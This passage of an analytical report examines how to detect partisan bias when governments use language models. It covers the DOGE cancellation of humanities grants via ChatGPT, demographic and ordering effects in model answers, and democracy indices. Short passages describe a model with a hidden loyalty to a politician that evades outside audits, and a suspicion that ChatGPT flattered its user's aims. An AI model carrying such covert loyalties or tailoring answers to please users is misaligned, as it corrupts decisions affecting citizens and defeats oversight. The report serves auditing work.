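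If a contractor runs the model, the agency may not know when it has been updated. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a betting test for a regulator who can only send questions to a model and wants to check that it still behaves like the approved version. The researchers removed the safety training from three language models and measured how toxic the answers became. The test usually needed only hundreds of questions, caught even the least altered versions of one model almost 80% of the time, and kept false alarms below 5%. A small partisan tilt would probably be harder to detect than missing safety training. The replay also covers only the AI's part of the decision, so the analyst still has to watch what officials do with its advice once the new version is in use.

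## What has been found in decisions made with language models?

In spring 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. Scholars and writers who lost their grants sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and testimony that show in detail how the employees did it. Researchers have also run experiments that isolate what affects a language model's answers, but these leave out the officials who write the model's instructions and act on its answers.

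The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports books, archives, museums and teaching. DOGE ended more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million, in the first days of April 2025. A federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, ruled against the government in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 7 May.

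### How ChatGPT helped to choose the grants

President Trump had ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated every grant awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, by how strongly it related to these subjects. They passed the results to DOGE's Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, neither of whom had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants", and made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

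Fox then used ChatGPT on the grants that the staff had rated as unrelated to the president's orders. He gave it one grant at a time, using only the short description in the agency's spreadsheet, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and the government conceded that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the full applications or the experts' reviews.

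Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes a longer version of the prompt, which also told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". At least two of the answers McMahon quotes use those phrases. Either ChatGPT did not follow the instruction or Fox changed the prompt at some point, and a log of prompt versions would show which.

Some of ChatGPT's answers were at least understandable, such as a yes for a documentary about Jewish women in slave labour during the Holocaust. Others made little sense, such as a yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, a museum of metalwork and recordings of Boston Pops concerts.

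Fox pasted the explanations into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to cancel. Neither he nor the government's lawyers could point to a case where he had disagreed with a yes and spared the grant. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, didn't know that the explanations came from ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them.

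One version of the letter told recipients that their grants no longer served "the agency's needs and priorities" and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. When the recipients sued, the government gave the court 27 documents and presented them as the full record, but none described the keyword searches or the use of AI. The government produced about 3,700 more documents after McMahon ordered it to.

### The government's defence

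The government argued that an elected administration may run programmes according to its own goals, reward merit and cut waste, and that it doesn't have to fund every kind of speech. It also argued that any discrimination between viewpoints came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

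She ruled the cancellations unlawful for three reasons. Congress had given authority over the grants to the NEH's chairperson, not to DOGE. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because DOGE had punished private speech for its supposed viewpoint and its association with the Biden administration. They also violated equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. Fox had testified, for example, that a film about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

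McMahon accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants, but she objected to cancelling existing ones on these grounds. She ordered the government to withdraw all the termination letters, whereas the judge in the first energy grant ruling restored only the seven grants in the lawsuit. But McMahon didn't order the government to pay the recipients immediately. She had already blocked the cancellations temporarily in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The day after the final ruling, it was still unclear whether the government planned to appeal, as Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

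### How much could an analyst have learned from the lists?

DOGE's final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel and about 40 to keep. An analyst who had only these lists would see very little disparity between groups of grants, because DOGE cancelled 97% of all the grants and almost any group would have a cancellation rate close to that.

McMahon points out, for example, that DOGE appears to have cancelled every grant about Indigenous Americans. How strongly this suggests bias depends on how many such grants there were. If there were 50, and DOGE had chosen at random which 40 grants to keep, there would be about a one in four chance that it would cancel all 50. With about 110 such grants, the chance would fall below 5%.

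The grants that survived look unusual as a group. They include grants for the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein, and for work on Victorian poets and a German theologian, while DOGE cancelled grants about countries in Africa, Asia and South America. But most of the surviving grants were for archival projects, so someone could argue that DOGE simply preferred to protect archives.

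The DEI label is more informative. DOGE had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as related to DEI, apparently using both the staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers. Cavanaugh agreed in his testimony that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list to keep. If all these counts cover the same grants, the totals were roughly:

| | Cancelled | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as DEI | 1,057 | 0 |
| Not marked | 420 | 40 |

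DOGE cancelled every grant labelled as DEI and about nine in ten of the others. McMahon found that the label was the only reason for the 1,057 cancellations. But many of those recipients might still have lost their grants if ChatGPT had answered no, because DOGE was cancelling nearly every grant awarded under Biden.

The lists would have been least useful for finding that preference, because the review started with grants from January 2021, and a comparison within it couldn't show that DOGE was singling out one president's grants. That evidence came from a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", which Cavanaugh had sent McDonald, and from McDonald's testimony that the aim was to start with "a clean slate".

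The prompt and the testimony also show that the tilt came from the instruction. Fox decided to look for DEI and cancel whatever he found, so even a perfectly accurate model would have produced a list of projects about minorities and women. ChatGPT's mistakes mostly seem to have made the tilt less precise by adding projects on Roman law and metalwork that nobody had an obvious political reason to dislike.

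This bias was repressive, because DOGE penalised people for the views it saw in their work. It was also partisan in a loose sense. DOGE targeted grants because a Democratic administration had awarded them, but it didn't record which party the scholars supported.

### Does the answer depend on who asks?

Two of the humanities grants, both for discussions involving veterans, come close to a paired test. ChatGPT answered yes for the one about Chinese American veterans and no for the one in West Texas. But the descriptions also differed in other ways, and Fox had asked about diversity, so a model following his instructions would naturally consider ethnicity. In an experiment, researchers can control what differs between two cases and ask questions to which ethnicity or gender is irrelevant.

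In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether a model's answers depend on how the user writes. They started with 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, along with each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before each test question, as if the same person had gone on to ask it, and measured how likely the model was to answer yes or no. They tested two freely available models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, which are both now fairly old.

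Some of the questions asked whether a person qualified for a US government benefit and included all the relevant facts about them. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified, although gender doesn't affect eligibility for these benefits.

The results for other subjects were less uniform. On questions about legal rights, Llama 3 gave women and non-binary people more favourable answers than men, while Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than white users. On factual questions about politically charged subjects such as climate change, both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary people and Hispanic users, and more conservative answers to Black users and older people.

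Kearney and colleagues found that in some subject areas, the models responded differently to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce a difference on only about 5% of questions, because they tested each one at a 5% significance level. The differences were in the probability of a yes, and were often too small to change the final answer.

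The average shifts were small. For benefits, the plotted effects are no larger than roughly 0.05 in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of a yes). If a model told 70% of men that they qualified, a shift of that size would mean it told about 69% of women the same. The invented benefits agency would need more than six years of claims to detect a one-point gap reliably. In a national system that decided 500,000 claims from women a year, about 5,000 women would lose out on benefits each year because of the same gap.

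The cause of these differences is less certain. For many of the conversations, the researchers who collected them had asked people to discuss their values or a controversial topic. Women and men may have raised different topics, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for the type of conversation, but not for everything people said in it.

This hardly matters for a factual question, because the answer shouldn't depend on the earlier conversation. It matters more in a search for partisan bias. If the models were partly reacting to users' stated political opinions, some of the differences attributed to gender or age could be political. Kearney and colleagues didn't compare users by party, so their results can't show whether this happened.

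### The advantage of being listed first

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, used a stricter paired design. Rozado asked 20 language models to choose which of two people should get something desirable, such as a promotion, university place or loan, or something undesirable, such as a layoff or eviction. In the gender experiment, each pair was a man and a woman with different qualifications. Rozado then swapped the genders and asked again.

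Because of the swap, a model that always picks the better-qualified person will choose the man in one version and the woman in the other, so it will select men and women equally often. If it selects women more than half the time, it must be reacting to the gender labels or the names.

Most of the models selected women slightly more often than men for desirable outcomes, and chose men and women almost equally for undesirable ones. Removing the gender field reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it, probably because the names still revealed gender. Ethnicity had almost no effect. A tiny difference appeared when Rozado combined all the models' decisions on desirable outcomes, and it disappeared without the ethnicity field.

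The order of the candidates in the prompt markedly affected the decisions. When the outcome was desirable, most of the models tended to prefer the candidate listed first.

A preference like this could produce a partisan tilt even if the model had no information about politics. Suppose a housing agency uses an AI to choose between pairs of applicants, one from a government district and one from an opposition district. The AI picks the first-listed applicant 60% of the time. The agency lists applicants by office number, which happens to put the government district's applicant first in 70% of pairs. The AI will therefore choose the government district's applicant 54% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%) and the opposition district's applicant 46% of the time.

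A test that swapped only the applicants' party labels would not detect the advantage of being presented first, because the order would stay the same. The agency should instead ask the AI about each pair in both orders and send the pair to an official if the answers conflict.

The effect may not occur if the AI judges each applicant separately. Rozado describes earlier research in which models favoured women when comparing two CVs but rated men and women about equally when assessing CVs one at a time. An agency should therefore test its AI in the format it actually uses. A model that scores single benefit claims fairly may still be biased when it ranks applicants for a limited number of flats.

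Rozado recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from the model while still monitoring outcomes by group. Doing the same for party would require someone outside the agency to hold the data on party affiliation, for the same reasons the Dutch student finance agency used the national statistics office.

### Would a model react to an applicant's party?

Neither Kearney and colleagues nor Rozado changed an applicant's party. A model would need to detect party to discriminate by it, and there is some evidence that a model can do this from ordinary text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) studied a small version of Llama using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right 64% of the time.

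The model's internal calculations contained much more information about party than its answers did. Tam trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes while processing text. Given one random tweet from each party, the probe correctly identified the Republican's about 94% of the time.

Tam also shifted the model's internal numbers along the direction that the probe had found. Shifting them one way led to output that described "Medicare for All", a plan for public health insurance, as fairer and more effective, while shifting them the other way led to output that called the plan a nightmare for taxpayers.

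Politicians' tweets are far more partisan than a typical benefits form, and Tam studied what the model wrote rather than how it treated applicants. But some government files contain political language, particularly applications for grants, broadcasting licences or permission to hold a protest. An agency can't assume that a model has no information about an applicant's party just because the form has no question about it.

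The benefits agency could test this directly by taking 1,000 old claims and making two copies of each. One copy would include a supporting letter from a governing-party councillor, and the other would include the same letter from an opposition councillor. A letter is better than a bare party label, which would look odd on a benefits form and might make the model behave differently.

Suppose the AI gives both copies the same answer for 960 of the claims. For 30 of the other 40, it approves only the copy with the governing party's letter, and for 10 it approves only the opposition's. The gap in approval rates is 2 percentage points. If party made no difference to the AI's decisions, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about once in 450 tests. Some of the 40 differences may be random, because language models can give different answers to the same input, but random differences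 should favour each party about equally often.

The agency would need about 8,400 claims from each party's voters to reliably detect a 2-point gap in the decision log. The paired test needs far fewer because it compares each claim with itself, which removes the variation between claimants. It also shows that the letter caused the difference, which the log alone couldn't show.

### Less than one response in 10,000

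In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of responses from its chatbot ChatGPT show any signs of political bias. A government could easily get the impression from this figure that political bias in language models has been solved.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of the company's own models. Staff wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or presenting political opinions as the model's own. The bias scores of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, were about 30% lower than those of its predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than emotionally charged conservative ones did.

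OpenAI then applied the same grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic to produce the 0.01% estimate. The denominator is *all* responses, including recipes, computer code and help with homework. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions, but it doesn't say how many do. The estimate could therefore mean very different things:

| Share of responses that are political | Share of those that could be biased |
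|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Up to 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Up to 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | All of them |

OpenAI also doesn't give the size of its sample. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, it would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen responses and find no bias in any of them.

The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that was also one of the models being tested. If it shares a slant with the model it is grading, it may score that slant as neutral. OpenAI tried to limit this by comparing the grader's scores with example answers that staff had written to illustrate objectivity, but those examples reflect the company's own view of what is objective.

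The grader also scores each response separately, so it can miss a difference between users. In Kearney and colleagues' experiment, a model might tell one person they qualify for a benefit and tell another in the same circumstances that they don't. Neither answer contains a political opinion or loaded language, so the bias is visible only when someone compares the two.

OpenAI measured how ChatGPT talks about politics, not how it would rule on people's cases. Most of the answers it gave Fox would probably have passed OpenAI's test, because they were short and polite and answered his question. A rule that agencies may buy only politically neutral AI wouldn't have stopped Fox either, because the question came from him.

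### Changing the applicant or changing the instruction

Paired tests usually change something about the applicant. With a complete log, an auditor can also keep the applicants the same and change the instruction. For the humanities grants, an auditor could give ChatGPT the same descriptions but ask whether each project was *mainly* about DEI, or supply a definition. The number of answers that changed would measure how much the results depended on Fox's wording.

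The same method could test whether ChatGPT guessed that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and tried to please him, as McMahon suspected but couldn't confirm. An auditor could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the user hoped to find projects unrelated to DEI, then see whether ChatGPT still classified the house in Albany as DEI. The auditor would need the exact prompt and the same version of the model, which may no longer be available.

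Paired tests still miss a tilt caused by something like the tenancy rule or by officials who override the AI. If the benefits agency's AI treats both claims the same way in all 1,000 pairs, but opposition districts are 3 points behind in the log, the analyst can stop suspecting the councillors' letters and look for another cause.

The opposite can happen too. If a councillor's letter changes the AI's approval rate by 2 points, but only one real claim in 50 includes such a letter, the effect on the overall approval rates is at most 0.04 points. An analyst would need about 20 million claims from each party's voters to detect a gap that small in the log, whereas the paired test could detect the 2-point effect in an afternoon.

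## What do the counts miss, and what would catch it?

Counting decisions works best when an AI treats many people in one group slightly worse than many people in another. It can miss some of the worst abuses, because the gap between the parties may barely change when a government refuses everyone, frightens people out of applying or bars a single rival. Bias in which cases enter the records can also make a harsh agency look lenient.

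### When the agency refuses everyone

Suppose the AI in the invented permit office starts refusing all 600 protest applications. There is no partisan gap, but an analyst could still find the problem by comparing protests with concerts and street parties, most of which get a permit. If the city moves protests to a separate police office, however, that office's log will contain only refused protests, and no comparison within it will reveal a problem.

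The analyst then has to look outside the log, to the previous year, when the city refused only 120 of the 600. Later years should be compared with that same year, because an office that tightens its rules gradually will never look much worse than it did the year before.

Comparisons with other countries need more care because in some places organisers only have to notify the police, so there are few refusals to count. The number of protests held per million inhabitants would be a better measure. Neither comparison proves repression, since a flood or an epidemic could also reduce the number of protests, but a city should easily be able to name a cause like that.

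### People who never apply

After a year of refusals, most organisers may stop applying. If only ten apply the next year, all with harmless causes, and the office refuses two, its refusal rate falls from 100% to 20%, the same as before the crackdown.

Fear of being monitored can keep people from applying for a benefit, and a log of decisions doesn't include people who never apply. Sania and colleagues cite earlier research that links predictive policing to self-censorship and less political engagement. Suppose the benefits agency's AI starts reading claimants' social media. Of 2,000 people who have attended protests and might qualify for a benefit, only 1,000 then apply. Of 2,000 similar people who haven't protested, 1,600 apply. The AI approves 70% of each group's claims, so the log shows no gap, but only 35% of the protesters get the benefit, compared with 56% of the others.

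A sudden drop in applications is a useful warning, but only a survey of people who didn't apply can show why they stayed away. The survey can be small if the difference between groups is large. A polling organisation would need only about 36 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 80% applying. It would need nearly 1,100 from each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80%.

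Honest answers are harder to get from people who are afraid. Pollsters could give half the respondents a list of four ordinary reasons for not claiming, such as long forms, and ask how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other half would see the same list plus a fifth reason, fear of what the agency might do with their information. If the average answer is 1.5 in the first half and 1.7 in the second, about 20% of people were afraid, and nobody has had to admit it. With 1,000 respondents, however, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points either way, so the method could detect widespread fear but not fear among a small minority. The pollsters would also have to find protesters to interview without creating a list that the police could seize.

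### One decision that outweighs the rest

Suppose an election office uses an AI to check the paperwork of 2,000 candidates, 1,000 from each side, and refuses to register 20 from each. The refusal rates are identical, but one of the opposition's 20 is the party's leader, who has the support of a third of the country. The other 39 refused candidates were running for village councils.

Weighting each refusal by the number of people who wanted to vote for the candidate would make the difference obvious. Few other decisions have such a natural weight. Nobody can say how many late benefit payments are as bad as one jailed journalist, so analysts who weight decisions should publish the results under several sets of weights.

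Weighting only draws attention to the case, though. The weighted gap comes almost entirely from one decision, and no calculation can show whether that decision was biased. Somebody has to read the leader's file, find the rule the office applied, and check whether it registered other candidates whose papers had the same defect. The law could require an independent review of every decision of certain kinds, such as refusing a candidate, banning a party or closing a broadcaster, even when the statistics look normal.

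Researchers who study whole countries have a similar tool in event data, which are records of individual incidents. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends event data for seeing how erosion happens in practice, but warns that they are hard to combine into figures that can be compared between countries.

### Tilts that cancel out

If the benefits agency wrongly refuses 150 opposition voters and the housing agency wrongly refuses 150 government voters, the national totals show no gap between the two groups. This could happen in a coalition government whose parties each run a ministry. The obvious remedy is to break the totals down by agency, office and type of decision, and to correct for the multiple comparisons.

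The analyst can also check how much the gaps vary between offices. Suppose 20 offices each decide 1,000 claims from each party's voters and approve about 70% of them. If every office is fair, the gaps should typically be about 2 points in either direction. If ten offices favour the government's voters by 6 points and ten favour the opposition's by 6, the average gap is still close to zero, but the typical gap is about 6 points, which is far too large to be luck.

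### A loyalty that rarely shows

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a language model can have a hidden loyalty to one politician that shows only in rare circumstances, and that testing the model from outside will usually miss it. Such a loyalty would affect too few decisions to alter the counts. The better protection is to control how the model is made and to record who trained it, on what data, and who could change it afterwards. Independent review of the most serious decisions would also help, because a rare intervention there would help the politician most.

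### How V-Dem scores a country

Barring an opposition leader might not alter an agency's statistics, but it should lower the country's score in a regime-level index.

V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts to measure over 600 attributes of democracy (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). The experts answer narrow questions about a country in a given year rather than rating "democracy" directly, and typically five to ten experts answer each question. One question is whether a national election was free and fair, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (yes, apart from minor errors).

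Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how strict each expert is and adjust for it (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, 2024). The model gives less weight to experts whose ratings rise when their colleagues' ratings fall. If the experts disagree, V-Dem reports a wider uncertainty range around the country's score.

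V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index combines five scores, each from 0 to 1. Two are largely factual: the share of citizens who can vote, and whether officials are elected. The other three, for freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections, each combine six to nine of the expert ratings.

The index averages two calculations, one that adds the scores and one that multiplies them. Suppose a country scores 1 on both factual measures, 0.9 on both freedoms and 0.1 on clean elections. With equal weights, for simplicity, the average of the five scores is 0.78, which would make the country look fairly democratic. Multiplying them gives 0.08, so the index would be 0.43, the midpoint of the two results. Knutsen and colleagues explain that multiplication suits attributes that are *necessary* for democracy, because a free press can't compensate for rigged elections.

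The headline figures in V-Dem's annual reports come from a broader index that also covers civil liberties and the checks on a government by courts and the legislature. Nord and colleagues report that the average country's score on this index has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak, back to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, the average has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak, back to its 1978 level. The difference comes entirely from the weighting, since both averages use the same expert answers.

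### Has democracy declined, or have the experts become gloomier?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether there was good evidence of a global decline in democracy. They looked for facts that require little judgment, such as whether governing parties lose elections. Governing parties had lost at a roughly constant rate since about 2000, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen. Leaders reached their term limits in 234 cases between 2000 and 2018 and made serious attempts to evade them in 60, with no clear trend over time. The evidence on the press was mixed. Governments were jailing more journalists, but killings of journalists had declined.

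Little and Meng offered two explanations for the difference. Leaders might have switched to subtler methods that only experts notice, or the experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because there were more news stories about dying democracies. They thought pessimism probably explained at least part of the difference, and that people who warn of a global decline should have to provide better evidence.

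They also checked whether gains in some countries were hiding losses in others, by looking separately at democracies and autocracies and at how much the changes varied across countries. Recent years had fewer large changes in either direction than earlier decades, so offsetting gains and losses did not explain the flat average.

Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help run V-Dem, replied that Little and Meng had measured too little of democracy. Modern leaders tend to weaken courts, the press and civil society while still holding elections. Among countries that V-Dem scores at 0.4 or above, its electoral index and Little and Meng's summary of objective facts are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16. They also argued that supposedly objective data often contain hidden judgments, and that an indicator that needs less judgment isn't necessarily less biased.

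Knutsen and colleagues found no sign that V-Dem's experts had become systematically gloomier. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports a similar result for the United States, where experts who had worked for V-Dem, or who were outspoken about American democracy on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than other experts. But Knutsen and colleagues conceded that if all of a country's experts became stricter at once, V-Dem's statistical model probably couldn't correct for it.

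Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested for this kind of pessimism with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts. About half the experts answered a question about how democracy was doing worldwide before one about their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), the first group rated the trend in their own country at 0.31 on average and the second at 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first group was clearly gloomier on a question about the quality of local restaurants, at 0.63 compared with 0.71.

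Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can separate their views about the world from their views about democracy in their own country, but the evidence is fairly weak. The margin of error on the democracy question is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on restaurants. And 88% of the experts already believed that global democracy had declined, so one more question could hardly affect them as much as years of bad news.

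Other researchers drew opposite conclusions from similar numbers. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues rebuilt democracy scores from a different set of observable facts and interpreted the result as evidence of backsliding. Little and Meng replied that the trend was almost identical to theirs and the changes were well within the margin of error. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* agreed with Little and Meng and called the claims of global decline overstated.

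Little and Meng respond to their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*. They note that nobody disputed their central finding that electoral competition had not declined, and they ask why leaders who have supposedly weakened people's rights aren't staying in power longer.

Little and Meng's data end in about 2020. Nord and colleagues report that the fall in the average country's score has been statistically significant since 2020, and that in 2025 the quality of elections was getting worse in 22 countries and better in seven. This strengthens the case for a real decline, but it doesn't fully answer Little and Meng's argument, because the significance test accounts for disagreement among the experts and not for a change of mood that they all share.

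Little and Meng want researchers to collect more objective data on civil liberties, rights and the growth of executive power. They mention that critics often cite the weakening of India's bureaucracy, but nobody has systematic data on whether it is part of a wider trend. Decision logs could supply some of this data. A monitor can count refused protest permits without asking an expert whether the country feels less free, but must still decide what qualifies as a protest.

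### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and sociology at Princeton, argues that outsiders who judge a government by checking its laws one at a time can approve every law and still miss the destruction of a democracy.

Scheppele, in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, illustrates this with Germany's interwar constitution. One article let the president dissolve parliament, as long as an election followed within 60 days. Another let him declare an emergency, which parliament could cancel. Both are reasonable rules. But in 1933 President Hindenburg, on the advice of his chancellor, Adolf Hitler, dissolved parliament and then declared an emergency before the election, when there was no parliament to cancel it.

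Modern leaders can assemble such combinations deliberately by borrowing the weakest rules from several democracies. Scheppele gives an example in *Autocratic Legalism*. American politicians often draw electoral districts to favour their own party, but the districts must have nearly equal populations. Germany lets district populations vary by up to 15% from the average, but allocates seats in proportion to each party's national vote, which corrects the result. A government that combined partisan boundaries with unequal districts, and left out both safeguards, could win an election it should have lost. If anyone complained, it could point out that each rule exists in a respectable democracy.

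Scheppele calls the result a "Frankenstate", after the monster made from parts of ordinary bodies. She introduced the term in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013). Her main case is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, rewrote the constitution after winning two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. The new constitution let a three-member council veto any budget that added to the national debt, and Fidesz effectively chose all three members, one for six years and another for twelve. It also let the president dissolve parliament if there was no budget by 31 March. Together, these rules let people chosen by Fidesz force a new election every year if another party won. Scheppele accepts that Fidesz may not have intended this.

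The Venice Commission, the main European body that advises on constitutions, sent separate teams to assess Hungary's laws on the media, the judges, elections and several other subjects. Scheppele thinks each team did excellent work, but none was responsible for assessing how the laws fitted together. The commission has since revised its checklist for the rule of law, which now mentions "checks and balances" 23 times, compared with once in the original, according to IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist of the Venice Commission*. The revision should help, but only if the same people read all the laws.

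### What separate monitors would miss

The same thing can happen with agencies. Suppose a campaign group needs a permit, charitable status and the use of a public hall. Each of three agencies approves 85% of applications from ordinary groups and 75% of those from groups that criticise the government. If the three decisions are independent, 61% of the ordinary groups get everything they need, but only 42% of the critical ones. Monitoring each agency separately would show a 10-point gap, although the gap in getting all three approvals is 19 points.

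One agency's rule can also take away the remedy for another's mistakes. Suppose the benefits agency suspends payments whenever its AI suspects fraud, and the legal aid office saves money by refusing to pay for lawyers for anyone under investigation. Either rule might be defensible alone, but together they leave people whom the AI has wrongly accused without benefits or a lawyer. Few of them will appeal successfully, and the benefits agency might then cite how few appeals succeed as evidence that its AI is accurate.

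Sania and colleagues found that AI systems spread across several organisations can escape oversight because responsibility for them is diffuse. To catch their combined effects, someone must follow people or groups from one agency to the next. A statistics office could do this by linking the agencies' records and releasing only totals, as the Dutch office did for student grants. A cheaper method is to recruit a few hundred volunteer organisations of different kinds and record what happens to each of their applications. Lawyers should also read the agencies' rules side by side to see how each rule affects the right to challenge the others.

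Scheppele's argument can be taken too far, because with hundreds of agencies and thousands of rules, a determined critic can always find some combination that looks sinister. Such a combination is worth worrying about if it has blocked people, or if a government could clearly use it to block its successor.

### From tilted decisions to democratic backsliding

Political scientists use "backsliding" to mean that a government is weakening the institutions that sustain democracy. A 3-point gap in benefit approvals doesn't show this, even if bias caused all of it. Many elected governments have favoured their own voters and then lost the next election. To infer backsliding from biased decisions, an analyst would want a tilt in the same direction across many agencies and over several years, with some connection to the opposition's ability to compete.

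The direction of the gaps is the easiest to check. If ten agencies were fair and their gaps were due to luck, the chance of all ten favouring the government's voters would be 1 in 1,024. But ten fair agencies could also produce this pattern for reasons other than luck, for example if the government's voters are mostly older and older people tend to have better paperwork. The analyst therefore has to adjust for such differences within each agency before comparing directions.

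A change of government is a better test. If the tilt switches to the new governing party's voters within a year or two, paperwork can't explain it. The switch would suggest that agencies favour whoever is in power. If the tilt stays where it was, the cause may be innocent, or the old government may have left loyal officials and rules behind, as with Hungary's budget council.

It matters whether a tilt persists, because democracies erode slowly. Knutsen and colleagues found it hard to see any global trend in changes over a single year, but between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem's electoral scores clearly fell in 32 countries and rose in 11. A brief tilt in an AI's decisions could come from one bad update, but a tilt that outlasts several updates, changes of staff and a public report about it is much harder to excuse as a mistake.

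Whether a tilt in decisions affects electoral competition is the most important thing to establish, and the hardest. Some decisions affect elections directly, such as those on candidates, party funding, broadcasting licences, protest permits and the identity documents people need to vote. A small tilt in these is more worrying than a large one in farm grants. A tilt in benefits can matter too if it grows before elections, is largest in closely contested districts or falls mainly on people who organise and donate. The government admitted a partisan tilt in the cancelled energy grants, but the cancellations don't show by themselves that Democrats became less able to win elections.

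Little and Meng ask why leaders aren't staying in power longer, which is a fair challenge to anyone who infers backsliding from agency data. But if analysts waited until incumbents stopped losing, the damage would already be done. For example, in V-Dem's assessment of the United States in 2025, Nord and colleagues report that the score for the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, while the scores for elections remained stable. When there is no visible effect on elections, an analyst could reasonably report that democracy is in danger, but should be slower to report that it has declined.

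### One model in many agencies

The calculation for ten agencies assumed that their tilts were independent. If all ten use the same AI model, a single flaw in it could tilt them all in the same direction, and the chance that this direction favours the government is about 1 in 2, not 1 in 1,024. Even if the tilts are not identical but have a correlation of 0.8, the correction for linked cases makes the ten agencies count as about 1.2 independent ones. In either case, agreement between the agencies is poor evidence that a minister planned the tilt.

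The harm is no smaller when agencies share a model that makes the same mistakes about the same people, and for some people it is worse. Suppose the benefits, housing and health agencies each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, one in 1,000 people who apply to all three would be wrongly refused by all three. If the agencies share a model, it could be as many as one in ten.

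An analyst can sometimes tell whether a tilt comes from the model or from a plan by looking at agencies that don't use the model. If they have the same tilt, the model can't be the whole explanation. If the tilt appeared in each agency when that agency adopted the model, the model is the likely cause. The analyst could also run old cases through a different model with the same instructions, because instructions from a minister's office might tilt any model.

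Decision logs don't show why the agencies all bought the same model. A government could choose one because it favours its supporters, and the evidence for that would be in procurement records and emails. Whatever the motive, the government should fix or replace the model as soon as it learns of the bias, and if it refuses, the bias is deliberate from then on.

### Should the findings become a national score?

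A single score would be much easier to publicise than a hundred reports about separate agencies. It could show that many small tilts add up to a large one, and allow comparisons between countries and over time. It would also rely less on experts' impressions, as Little and Meng asked.

Combining agencies' scores into one requires someone to decide how much each agency matters. Suppose nine agencies score a perfect 1 and the election office scores 0.1. The average is 0.91, which makes a country with rigged elections look excellent. Multiplying the scores gives 0.1, but the result would be the same if the bad agency issued fishing licences. V-Dem can justify multiplying some of its scores because it starts with a definition of democracy in which certain attributes are necessary. There is no accepted equivalent for a country's agencies.

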